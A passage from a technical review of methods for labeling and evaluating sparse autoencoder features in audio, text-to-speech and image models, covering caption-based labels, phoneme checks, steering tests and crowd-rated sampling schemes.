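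"A man is speaking" is a good caption for a man saying "ba" by the standards of this training data. It becomes a problem only when someone uses it to explain a feature, because it also fits most other speech. Aparin and colleagues report no detection or simulation scores for their caption-based labels, so it is unclear how many are this vague.

### What captions leave out

A stronger captioner would help, but captions lose some kinds of information much more than others. In *STAR-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write detailed captions of recordings and then answer questions from the captions alone. On two existing benchmarks, accuracy fell by only 5.9% and 9.0% compared with answering from the sound itself.

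Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark around sounds that are hard to put into words. One task is to reorder three shuffled segments of a recording, such as water filling a container. Others are to identify where a sound comes from or how its source is moving. Answering from captions cut accuracy by 31.5% on the questions about time and 35.2% on those about space. The same model wrote the captions and answered the questions, so poor caption reading can't explain why the losses were so much larger on this benchmark.

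For feature labeling, this means that captions may be adequate for "dog barking" and poor for a change in pitch, loudness or timing.

Captions can also be wrong. For *LAION-BVD* (2026), a large video dataset, people checked 134 audio captions written by a recent model. Most were faithful to the recording, but substantial errors were more common than in video captions.

### Checking features against phonemes

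Aparin and colleagues also looked for phonetic features using phoneme alignments instead of captions. Software produces these alignments from a recording and its transcript, without the captioner or GPT-4o mini, so they serve as external ground truth.

The researchers used alignments of 1,000 recorded passages to label each feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames on which the feature was active. They then tested the labels on 1,000 passages from the same collection of audiobooks, counting a frame as correct if at least one active feature was labeled with the right phoneme. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

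The rule is lenient, because one correct label is enough however many wrong ones accompany it. Suppose n labeled features are active in a frame, and each label is right with probability q, independently of the others. The frame then counts as correct with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

English has about 40 phonemes, so a label assigned at random would be right about one time in 40. The study gives a feature a label only if the label fits more than half of the feature's active frames, so q should be above 0.5 on similar speech. The table shows what the rule would give in both cases.

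| Labeled features active in a frame | Random labels (q = 1/40) | Barely qualifying labels (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.22 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.72 | above 0.99 |

If all 50 active features had random labels, 72% of frames would count as correct. Three or four labels per frame, each right only half the time, would be enough to match the published figures. Real features tend to be wrong together, so they would need to be somewhat more numerous or more accurate. Aparin and colleagues don't report how many features received a phoneme label or how many of those are active in a typical frame. They also don't give the activation threshold they set for this test or say whether the labeling and test passages overlap.

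The accuracy figures are therefore closer to recall than to ordinary classification accuracy. The right phoneme is usually among the labels of the active features, but those labels may not be enough to identify it. A stricter test would accept only the label of the most active feature, or the label with the most votes. Shuffling the phoneme labels among the features, as Chen did with text labels, would show how much of the 0.92 comes from the scoring rule.

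Even so, the results are hard to explain unless some features track particular phonemes. Aparin and colleagues found further evidence for this in recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet, where one or two features were enough to tell one vowel from the others. Erasing the letter "A" required removing 1,152 features, so information about a vowel is also spread widely. Since the models do represent phonetic detail, the labeling pipeline is probably the reason the caption-based labels lack it.

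The alignments are also limited because they cover only phonemes. A feature that responds to the whole syllable "ba", which has two phonemes, might get the vowel's label, or no label if neither phoneme fills more than half of the feature's frames.

Searching with existing dataset labels has the same limit. In such a search, one HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6, and others picked out laughter and sneezing, but no single feature reliably detected animal sounds. The captions nevertheless produced the label "birds chirping". That feature may detect birds but be too narrow to detect animals in general, or the label may be wrong. It is hard to know which without a score for the label.

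### How AR&D chooses clips and features

*AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a model that takes audio and text as input and outputs text. Its pipeline keeps whole clips instead of joining fragments, and selects both the clips and the features before writing any labels.

For each feature, the pipeline ranks about 118,000 clips by a *representativeness score*:

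r = μ × c

Here μ is the feature's average activation over the clip, and c is its coverage, the share of the clip's tokens on which it is active. An audio token covers a short stretch of sound. Suppose two clips have 100 tokens each. The feature has an activation of 10 on 5 tokens of the first clip and an activation of 1 on 50 tokens of the second. Its average activation is 0.5 in both, but r is 0.025 for the first clip and 0.25 for the second.

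Faisal and colleagues want to avoid clips in which a feature is active only for an instant, since such a short stretch may not contain a recognizable sound. That makes sense for rain or an engine, but when a feature responds to a brief event, such as a consonant or a rise in pitch at the end of a question, the same score can rank the strongest examples lower.

The four clips with the highest r become the activating examples, and the four with the lowest serve as a contrast. A coherence filter then checks whether the top four resemble one another. It uses CLAP, a model that turns both sounds and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a sound and a fitting description get similar lists. The feature's score is

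m = (E_H − E_L) / (σ + ε)

where E_H is the average similarity between pairs of top clips, E_L is the same average for the bottom clips, σ measures how much the similarities vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A feature scores high if its top clips are alike and its bottom clips are not. With four clips in each group, each average rests on only six pairs.

The pipeline keeps the 5,000 features with the highest m. Faisal and colleagues don't give the total number of features, but a model of this size typically has about 4,000 numbers per token, and their main SAE has eight times as many features. That would make around 30,000, of which the filter would keep roughly one in six. The captioning model SeaLLM-Audio-7B describes the top four clips for each remaining feature. Llama 3 70B then receives the captions and the instruction "Describe the common sound-related concept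 present among these captions." This instruction implies that the captions share a concept and doesn't mention the option of answering that they don't.

### Comparing labels with dataset categories

Faisal and colleagues compared their labels with the categories of FSD50K, a collection of sound recordings that people have tagged. CLAP measured the similarity between labels and category names, and an algorithm paired them off so each label matched at most one name. Pairs with a similarity below 0.7 didn't count as matches. For layer 26 of the model, precision was 0.55, recall was 0.65 and F1 was 0.60.

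This F1 measures agreement between names, so it isn't comparable with the F1 of a detection test. The paper doesn't explain exactly which labels and names the algorithm paired. It can't have paired all 5,000 labels with the 200 categories of FSD50K at once, because then at most 200 labels could have matched and precision would have been 0.04 or less. It may have compared them clip by clip.

The alternatives that Faisal and colleagues tried are more informative than the absolute F1 score. Choosing clips at random gave an F1 of 0.15, and using the model's original neurons instead of SAE features gave 0.08. Ranking clips by average activation alone gave 0.42 and by coverage alone gave 0.45, so combining the two seems to help, at least for the kinds of sounds in FSD50K.

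The comparison between layers is less certain because the paper reports the same coherence scores (9.17, 9.31 and 9.33) for layers 5, 16 and 26 in one table and for layer 26 at three SAE sizes in another. One of the two tables is presumably mislabeled.

### What the expert ratings can show

The strongest-looking result comes from a listening study. Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, wrote their own descriptions, and rated from 0 to 5 how well the automatic labels captured the core properties of the sound. Labels for SAE features averaged 4.29, and labels for the original neurons averaged 2.13. If the reported spread of 0.81 is across concepts, the average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.22, so the random choice of concepts can't explain a gap of more than two points.

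But the 50 concepts came from features that had already passed the coherence filter. Four clips that resemble one another are easier to caption consistently, easier to summarize and easier for a listener to match with a short label. The average of 4.29 therefore applies to the features the pipeline selected, and we can infer little from it about the other 25,000 or so.

The filter also makes the comparison with neurons hard to interpret. Its cutoff was 5,000, so it would have kept every neuron in a layer of about 4,000, unless Faisal and colleagues used a different, unstated cutoff for neurons. Even the most coherent neuron scored 1.14 on m, compared with 9.33 for the best SAE feature. No label can describe four unrelated clips well, so the gap in ratings may mostly show that the neurons' clips had less in common, a difference due to the SAEs and the filter rather than the quality of the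 labeling.

Wu and colleagues' earlier study used no filter. They chose 120 neurons at random from a sound classifier, ten from each layer, and rated summaries of the captions at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 62% of the way up the scale, compared with 86% for the filtered study's 4.29 out of 5. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to filtering, but random selection gives a much better idea of how the method performs on a typical unit.

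The experts also rated each label on the same clips that had produced it. They heard no new clips that activated the feature and none that didn't, so a label as broad as "a man is speaking" could get a high rating for the "ba" feature. Asking the experts for their own descriptions was a useful precaution, especially if they wrote them before seeing the automatic labels. But four clips may be too few for an expert to notice what sets them apart from other speech.

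Another weakness is that the same model, CLAP, selected the features, matched their labels with the FSD50K categories, and measured how closely the labels agreed with the experts' descriptions (0.84, against 0.47 for neurons). According to *CLAP* (2022), the model was trained on about 128,000 pairs of sounds and captions. More than half of these came from AudioCaps and Clotho, the collections used for AudioSAE's captioner, and most of the rest came from the training part of FSD50K. CLAP may well have the same blind spots for speech as the captioner.

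If CLAP is insensitive to pitch, a feature that responds to rising pitch passes the filter when its top clips happen to have similar voices and backgrounds, and fails when they don't, regardless of pitch. Faisal and colleagues give "rising pitch" as an example of what a feature might capture, with "high tone" as its label. These are different properties, since a voice can rise from low to medium pitch without being high.

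The expert ratings are the better evidence because they depend less directly on CLAP. But Faisal and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, so an average rating could come from one rater or ten. They also don't report what the experts' expertise was, whether they knew which method had produced each label, or how well they agreed.

Steering provides some evidence for the labels that doesn't depend on CLAP or the experts. Faisal and colleagues changed features whose labels related to emotion or gender and counted how often the model's answer moved to the target. It moved from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of cases and from "happy" to "angry" in 47%, compared with 13% and 4% for neurons. So at least some of the labels name properties that the features affect. But Faisal and colleagues don't report the effect of steering unrelated SAE features equally strongly, and emotion and gender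 are broad categories that a caption can easily mention. They leave finer vocal cues to future work.

### Whether audio models can label features at all

Some researchers give the labeler the audio clips instead of captions. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, compared two ways of labeling features in MusicGen, a music generator. Gemini 1.5 Flash proposed labels after receiving the ten clips that most strongly activated each feature, while ready-made classifiers supplied tags for genre, mood and instruments. Participants heard three clips, chose the best of several labels and rated their confidence that it described what the clips had in common. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the classifier tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels.

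The simpler labels did better, although the classifiers can only choose from fixed lists. However, people may feel more confident about a familiar tag such as "piano" than about a more precise description, even if the tag is no more accurate. For each method, 40 participants judged ten features each. This covered 400 features with only one person per feature, so the study can't show whether listeners agree.

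Singh and colleagues also compared four Gemini models, using another version of CLAP to score how well the labels fitted the music. The oldest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored higher than three newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps it was better at this task, but the score may also penalize detailed labels that CLAP can't match to the sound. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations for scoring labels.

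They also filtered features, but by how often each one was active, keeping those active in 1% to 25% of the tracks. In one SAE, this left only 412 of 65,536 features to label. Because this filter doesn't consider whether the clips sound alike, it gives less of an advantage to features that are easy to describe.

Human listening is slow. Singh and colleagues estimate that just playing ten 10-second clips for each of 655 features takes about 18 hours. Describing the clips can also be difficult. Wu and colleagues first tried crowd workers but found their descriptions unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to put into words what a group of sounds has in common. They ended up rating the labels themselves, so the raters were skilled but not independent.

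A labeler's software sometimes discards the evidence before the model receives it. Liu and colleagues made 20 stereo recordings in which the right channel was the exact inverse of the left. People could easily recognize the sounds, but the models tested failed every time because they average the two channels first, which cancels the signal completely. A labeling pipeline that included a simple known-answer control like this would catch the fault before producing thousands of labels.

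Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded that audio models could not yet describe SAE features as reliably as language models describe text features. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Instead of labeling features in natural language, Paek and colleagues measured pitch, loudness and brightness of tone with standard audio software, then trained simple classifiers to predict those measurements from the features.

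The classifiers identified pitch correctly 75% to 87% of the time, choosing among 66 possible values, and brightness only 17% to 46% of the time, choosing among 20. A classifier's weights show which features contribute to a given pitch, and anyone can check the result without listening to a clip. But the classifiers draw on many features at once, so high accuracy doesn't mean that any single feature represents one pitch.

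## A speech generator whose features fire on text and on sound

Studies of text features and studies of audio features usually differ in the model, the SAE, the labeler and the test, so a gap between their scores is hard to interpret. CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system, removes most of these differences because its language model processes text and sound in one sequence. In June 2026, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues used it to compare the two kinds of feature directly in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took text features and audio features from the same SAE, then labeled and scored both with the same model.

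### Sorting the features

CosyVoice3's language model first receives a text prefix, which contains an instruction (for example, a description of the voice) and the words to be spoken. The speech tokens come after a boundary marker, and each one covers 40 milliseconds of sound. Other parts of the system turn these tokens into a waveform.

Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active on each token. They ran the model over recorded speech and its transcripts and found the 20 positions where each feature was most active. A feature counts as audio if at least 16 of the 20 are speech tokens, as text if at most four are, and as mixed otherwise. In layer 20 of 24, which they studied in most detail, about 74% of the features are audio, 22% are text and 4% are mixed. The proportions vary widely between layers. In layer 12, 47% are mixed, and in the last layer,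 83% are text.

Gemini 3.0 Pro then writes a one-sentence label. For a text feature, it receives passages with the active token marked. For an audio feature, it receives 1-second clips of the original recordings, centered on the active speech token, with a note in the prompt that the relevant moment is near the middle. For a mixed feature, it receives both. Some of the labels name individual speech sounds, such as "k", which the captioner used by Aparin and colleagues missed.

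### The scores

The labeler works from the five strongest examples of a feature. Gemini also acts as the scorer. It receives the label and a mix of lower-ranked examples and negatives taken from other features, and rates from 0 to 10 how well each item fits the label. Koriagin and colleagues scored all 668 mixed features in layer 20, along with 668 text features and 668 audio features.

| Features | Evidence | AUROC in layer 20 | Range across layers |
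|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Passages with the active token marked | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 1-second clips | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | Both | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

The scorer rates an activating example above a negative one about 92 times out of 100 for text features, 65 for audio features and 56 for mixed features, where guessing would give 50. The typical audio label therefore carries some information and the typical mixed label very little.

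Individual labels' scores vary widely around the averages. The labels for "k", "ing" and "if or ef" had perfect scores, while "the sound of human laughter" scored only 0.75, although people recognize laughter much more easily than a consonant. But these examples are hand-picked, and each score seems to rest on few items. Several features have a balanced accuracy of 0.917, which a single mistake among six positives would produce.

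The scoring examples also appear to come from the same top 20 as the labeling examples, so the test covers only very strong activations. Koriagin and colleagues don't say whether they allowed several positions from one recording. If they did, a scoring clip could be almost identical to a labeling clip, because windows around neighboring speech tokens overlap by 96%.

### Why audio labels might score lower

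As with any sound, the labeler or the scorer may misidentify what is in the clip, or the feature may have no consistent pattern to describe. Here the 1-second clip may also leave out the relevant evidence. More than one of these causes may apply.

Part of the gap may also arise because the text features are unusually simple. Most respond to a single word, punctuation mark or fragment, such as "ang" in "angry" and "hanging". Heap and colleagues found that features this simple can score well even in untrained networks. An audio feature that responds to a tone of voice would be harder to describe, even if the labeler perceived the tone perfectly.

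The clips also make the audio test harder because they locate a feature's activation less precisely than a marked token does. A second of speech contains roughly a dozen speech sounds. If a feature responds to a sound that makes up 5% of speech sounds, then 46% of random 12-sound clips (1 − 0.95¹²) contain it. A scorer that recognizes the sound perfectly but ignores its position can't tell these negatives from the positives. Its AUROC would be 0.54 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.77, even though the label is correct.

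For other features, one second is too short. Speaking rate, for example, is hard to judge from only four or five syllables. The clip also doesn't match what the language model had processed when the feature became active. The model works from left to right, so it had processed the whole text prefix and all the earlier speech, but none of the later speech. The labeler gets half a second of sound on either side of that moment and no prefix. If a feature is active during speech because the instruction asked for a shrill voice, the labeler has to infer this from the sound alone.

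Some evidence suggests that the audio features themselves are less clean. In layer 20, the share of variance the SAE explains is 0.08 lower at speech positions than at text positions. But some features track properties that Koriagin and colleagues could identify without Gemini. Using the dataset's own labels, they found that the best single feature in layer 20 separated emotional from neutral speech with an average AUROC of 0.887. That figure may be too high, because the emotional and neutral recordings came from different collections and a feature could respond to differences in recording conditions.

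The low score for mixed features may come from the prompt, which asks for the relation between text and sound if there is one, and otherwise for the side that dominates. A label that describes only the text will fit the positive passages but not the positive clips. Scoring passages and clips separately would show how often this happens. It would also give a better comparison of text and sound, because a given feature, such as one for the word "middle", has the same label in both.

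### How well audio models perceive speech

Tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the model that wrote the labels, suggest that it can detect most differences in tone of voice but often fails to use them without a direct comparison. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used synthetic speech to produce the same words in two emotional tones and asked which of two replies suited the speaker. Given one version, Gemini was right 65.3% of the time, close to the median of 63% for human listeners. Given both versions to match to the replies, it was right 91.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both tests. A labeler might therefore do better with pairs of clips that differ only in the relevant property.

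The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro with professional annotators on sound events in 200 clips. They agreed on 76.2%, with a kappa of 0.47. In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was the best of several models at marking stressed words and pauses, but its F1 for pauses was only 0.53.

Phonetic detail is difficult even for newer models. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and correctly identify mispronounced sounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 of 0.72 on adult actors' speech and 0.58 on children's. In synthetic speech, it caught 72% of the errors in single words but only 24% of the same errors in full sentences.

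Models may also infer speech sounds from the words they recognize. In *PRiSM*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe the individual sounds in accented English. Its error rate was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% for a program that looked up the standard pronunciation of the written words. For Levantine Arabic, *SHAMS* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash had a character error rate of 20.5% when it transcribed the sounds directly and 18.9% when it first wrote down the words and then converted them. This could explain why "k" and "ing" did so well in CosyVoice3, since a model that recognizes the words in a clip can infer that they contain these sounds. A feature for an unusual way of pronouncing "k" would be a harder test.

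Results for pitch, loudness and rhythm vary more. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio judged pronunciation and speaking rate about as accurately as chance. In *VocalGrad* (2026), Ryu and Yanaka changed one property of a short recording over time and asked people and models whether it increased or decreased. People were right 94.4% of the time, while five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to 50%.

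But Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered about 75% of questions about speaker and emotion, and about 75% of questions about stress and intonation. Nineteen open models averaged 47% and 34%, respectively. When a synthetic voice read the same words, Gemini's accuracy fell by 26 to 28 points, so it must have been using the sound as well as the words. Peng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models. The classifiers detected pitch differences even when the models' answers about them were no better than chance, which means a model can fail to report a sound that it represents internally.

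Finding the middle of a clip may be a separate problem. In *PitchBench*, Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models when a single musical tone started or stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro never came within a quarter of a second of the correct time. Attending to the middle of a clip is easier than giving an exact time, and speech differs from isolated tones, but a quarter of a second covers about six of CosyVoice3's speech tokens.

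Given these studies, perceptual errors probably occur in both labeling and scoring. None of them used CosyVoice3's 1-second clips, so they can't show how much of the gap between text and audio such errors explain.

### When one model labels and scores

Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is circular. Gemini writes the labels and also scores them, so any error it makes consistently will raise the scores. They call for human evaluation and for a comparison with other scorers.

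Shi and colleagues found that speech models, including Gemini, have trouble telling "th" from "f". Suppose a feature responds to "th", as in "three", and Gemini labels it "f". When Gemini scores new clips of "th", it again mistakes the sound for "f" and gives high ratings. Most of the negatives contain neither sound near the middle and get low ratings, so the wrong label scores well. If Gemini confused the sounds at random, the ratings would be inconsistent and the score would fall. The scores behind the 0.653 average may therefore be too high for some features and too low for others.

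Another company's model would help as the scorer only if it made different errors, and many models have trouble telling "th" from "f" by sound. Negative examples that contain a real "f" would test the label more directly, if the scorer could tell the two sounds apart. The published test doesn't systematically include such examples, and Koriagin and colleagues point out that it doesn't test labels against closely related features.

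### Separating the explanations

A crossed experiment could separate most of these causes. Trained listeners and a model would each label the same features, then each score both sets of labels on new clips. The table shows the expected results for each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Model labels, model scores | Model labels, people score | People label, model scores | People label, people score |
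|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler misidentifies the sound | Low | Low | High | High |
| Scorer misidentifies the sound | Low | High | Low | High |
| Labeler and scorer make the same error | High | Low | Low | High |
| Clip lacks the relevant evidence | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Feature has no consistent pattern | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Repeating the test with longer clips and the text prefix would help with the last two rows, because better evidence should raise the scores only if there is a pattern to find. The experiment should also include text features, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a model scored experts' labels lower than machine-written ones even on plain text. A low score for human labels may therefore have nothing to do with hearing.

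Human listeners need checking too. Shi and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel 100 recordings from each of two older datasets, and the annotators' F1 against the original labels was only 0.42 on one dataset and 0.66 on the other. Low scores from people could mean that a sound is ambiguous or that the listeners missed it. Clips whose correct labels are known, such as actors' recordings of scripted sounds, would show which listeners and models can tell the sounds apart.

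Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, ran the first half of such an experiment on another speech generator, Qwen3-TTS. Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled 500 SAE features from whole recordings and then judged which new recordings fitted each label. Its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% with labels shuffled among features, so the labels contain real information. But labels for random directions in the network reached 60%. An intruder test separated SAE features from random directions more clearly. Gemini found the odd recording among 11 in 43% of trials for SAE features and 25% for random directions, while chance was 9%.

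Diwan and colleagues counted a feature as validated if it passed the intruder test, if Gemini applied its label with at least 75% accuracy, and if relabeling gave a similar description. Of the 500 features, 92 met all three criteria. Paid listeners then applied the labels of 50 validated features and were right 64.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for 50 features that had failed.

That is some independent support for the validated labels, but the listeners did much worse than the 75% required of Gemini. The listeners may have missed real differences, or Gemini may have made the same errors when labeling and scoring. Some drop is also expected because some features pass a threshold by luck and do worse when tested again. Without labels written by people, the study can't separate these causes.

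The validated features were also a skewed sample. Of the 92 features, 72 describe types of voice, such as British narrators or breathy storytellers. Voice cloning may require many such features, but Diwan and colleagues suggest the judge may also find voice quality easier to perceive and describe than other properties. If so, keeping only validated features could give a false impression of what the network represents.

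### Steering as a check on the labels

Steering avoids the circularity if something other than Gemini measures the result. Koriagin and colleagues changed a feature's activation z on speech tokens only, leaving the text alone:

z′ = z ± α × Z̄

Z̄ is the feature's typical activation scale and α is the strength of the change. The experiment steered three features in layer 20, using 40 voices and ten texts, and measured the resulting speech.

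Steering the first feature, labeled "laughter-like vocal events", at α = 60 raised a detector's average laughter probability from 0.015 to 0.791. The second feature is labeled "speaker-gender cues". A classifier's average probability that the speaker was male was 0.629 without steering, 0.944 with α = 50 in one direction, and 0.063 in the other. The shift occurred with both male and female voices. The third feature is labeled "speech-rate variation". The voiced part of the recordings normally lasted 3.96 seconds, but steering lengthened it to 10.57 seconds when slowing speech and shortened it to 2.75 seconds when speeding it up. Koriagin and colleagues report that the words stayed the same.

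These results confirm that each feature can influence roughly the property described by its label. If Gemini had mistaken coughing for laughter, a good laughter detector should not have responded so strongly. The labels can also be used to make predictions about new speech, which is a stricter test than describing existing clips.

However, other models still score the outcomes. A laughter detector may respond to breathing or distortion, and a gender classifier may respond mainly to pitch. If the gender classifier does, "voice pitch" would be a better label than "speaker-gender cues". Koriagin and colleagues report no listening test that could settle this. Duration is more objective, but it doesn't show whether the speech sounds natural.

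The changes were also very large, 50 or 60 times the feature's typical scale. As Paulo and colleagues noted for text, a strong enough intervention can make almost any model produce one kind of output. Steering unrelated features equally strongly would help test whether that happened here, but the study doesn't report this comparison. Diwan and colleagues did compare SAE features with random directions in Qwen3-TTS, at lower strengths, and found that random directions had almost no effect on the target property. They also found that unintended changes to other properties grew as the steering became stronger.

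Three successes are weak evidence about the other labels. Koriagin and colleagues looked for promising features by steering candidates and measuring the resulting speech, so these three are probably among the best. They also report no detection scores for these three, so it is unclear whether a high score predicts successful steering.

Speech features, like text features, can have effects that don't match what activates them. In Qwen3-TTS, the two SAE features that best predicted a recording's duration barely changed it when Diwan and colleagues steered them. A steering test therefore can't prove that a label is wrong or that it covers everything that activates the feature.

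## Image features rated by crowd workers

Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, so researchers who label the neurons of image classifiers can ask ordinary people to check the labels. They often hire workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where a judgment costs a few cents at most. But the most common kind of study would not reveal when a label is far too broad, and the workers make more mistakes than one might expect.

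### Ratings of the top images

Raters usually see a neuron's label next to the images that activate the neuron most strongly, and say how well the label fits. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), for example, three workers per neuron looked at the top ten images and rated the label on a five-point scale. On average, they agreed with the labels.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduces the Describe-and-Dissect method, uses the same design and also asks raters to choose the best of several labels. The researchers doubt that any choice of top images is fair to every method. They ranked images by the neuron's average activation, but ranking by peak activation would probably have suited one rival method better.

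*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asks participants whether a feature is interpretable. They see pictures of what activates the feature, without a label, and answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". Like an intruder test, this shows whether the examples have something in common but doesn't test a description of it.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the share of top images that fit a label is the label's recall. Raters never see images on which the neuron is inactive, so they can't notice when the label fits those too. When the researchers tested over-broad labels, recall didn't fall for any neuron. The experts who rated AR&D's audio labels faced the same limitation.

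Top images also show very little of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how its predictions changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but also responds more weakly to dog-like animals. Raters who saw only its top images would probably approve the label "skiing".

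### Scoring a label on the whole dataset

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, ask raters about images from the whole dataset instead. The score they want to estimate is the correlation between a neuron's activations and the raters' answers:

ρ = (1/N) × Σ AᵢCᵢ

Aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and Cᵢ records whether the label applies to that image. Both are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sum runs over all N images. The result is the Pearson correlation from the simulation test, with people in place of the scorer. It falls when a label is too broad or too narrow. In Oikarinen and colleagues' earlier comparison of metrics, it also best separated correct from incorrect labels for neurons whose function was known, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for recall.

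Rating every image is expensive. One judgment of one image costs $0.004, so having three raters judge each of the team's 50,000 images would cost $600 per label. A small random sample is cheap but usually misses rare concepts. If a label applies to 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them, and it then gives no information about how the neuron responds to the concept.

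### Choosing which images to rate

The team's solution is *importance sampling*, which means choosing informative images more often and then correcting for having done so. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, first estimates how likely the label is to apply to each image. Let Sᵢ be this estimate, on the same scale as Cᵢ. The probability of choosing image i is then

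qᵢ = 0.8 × |AᵢSᵢ| / Σ|AⱼSⱼ| + 0.2 / N

The first term favors images that probably contribute a lot to the correlation, such as those on which the neuron is strongly active and SigLIP detects the concept. The second term gives every image some chance of being selected, so raters can find examples that SigLIP missed.

Raters then judge n images chosen this way. Because the sample contains too many of the favored images, each has to count for less:

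ρ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [(1/N) / qᵢ] × AᵢCᵢ

The factor in square brackets is an image's chance of selection in a random sample divided by its actual chance. An image 100 times as likely to be chosen counts one-hundredth as much. No image can count more than five times as much as it would in a random sample, because qᵢ is never below 0.2/N. The mean and spread of the raters' answers over the whole dataset are also unknown, so they presumably have to be estimated from the same weighted sample.

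Suppose ten of 10,000 images contribute 500 each to the sum and the rest contribute almost nothing, so ρ is 0.5. A random sample of 100 misses all ten images about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then close to zero. If half of all draws instead come from the ten images, each of the ten has a 0.05 chance of selection on every draw, and its weighted contribution is 500 × (0.0001 / 0.05) = 1. About 50 of the 100 draws contribute 1 and the others almost nothing, so the estimate is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05.

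The benefit depends on whether SigLIP recognizes the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports the average relative error of the estimated correlation for ResNet-50 neurons with 180 images, assuming raters make no mistakes.

| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
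| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

For about half the neurons, SigLIP detects the concept almost perfectly, and guided sampling cuts the error more than sevenfold. When SigLIP does little better than guessing, guided sampling has almost no advantage over random sampling.

### What a "yes" is worth

Workers make mistakes, and when a concept is rare, most of the images they accept may not contain it. The team first estimated that a worker's answer is wrong 13% of the time. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images. A worker would correctly accept 87 of the 100, but also wrongly accept 1,287 of the other 9,900. If a worker accepts an image, the chance that the concept is present is therefore only 6%. If three workers judge each image, they would unanimously accept about 66 images with the concept and 22 without it, which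 raises the chance to 75%.

The same reasoning works for any number of votes. If k out of m raters say "yes", each errs with probability η, and the concept has a prior probability p of being present, Bayes' rule gives

P(present) = p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − p)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The team uses this probability as the image's answer, instead of a majority vote. It later revised the error rate to about 23%, which makes each vote much weaker evidence.

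| Votes | 13% error, 1% prior | 23% error, 1% prior | 23% error, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Two yes, one no | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Two yes | 31% | 10% | 37% |
| Three yes | 75% | 27% | 66% |

The 1% prior is right for a randomly chosen image. Guided sampling selects more images that contain the concept, so a "yes" is more likely to be correct. Oikarinen and colleagues use a prior of 5% for every image in one version of the analysis and SigLIP's estimate for each image in another. In the first version, any prior between 2% and 20% worked about as well.

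Errors at this rate could make even a perfect label look poor. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 1% of images that contain its labeled concept, so the true correlation is 1. With one rater per image and a 23% error rate, the measured correlation would be about 0.13, no matter how many images people rated. A majority vote among three raters would raise it to 0.21, and Bayesian pooling with the 5% prior would raise it to 0.35.

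The loss seems to be smaller in practice. The team tested the method on ten neurons, using ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. With 180 images and three raters per image, the estimated correlations were off by about 25% with the 5% prior and about 20% with the SigLIP prior. Most images obviously don't contain the concept, and raters probably make fewer mistakes on those.

The final study tested 1,000 labels, each with 180 images and three raters per image, and cost $2,160. The team estimates from simulations that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. An earlier version used 90 images and two raters and cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000.

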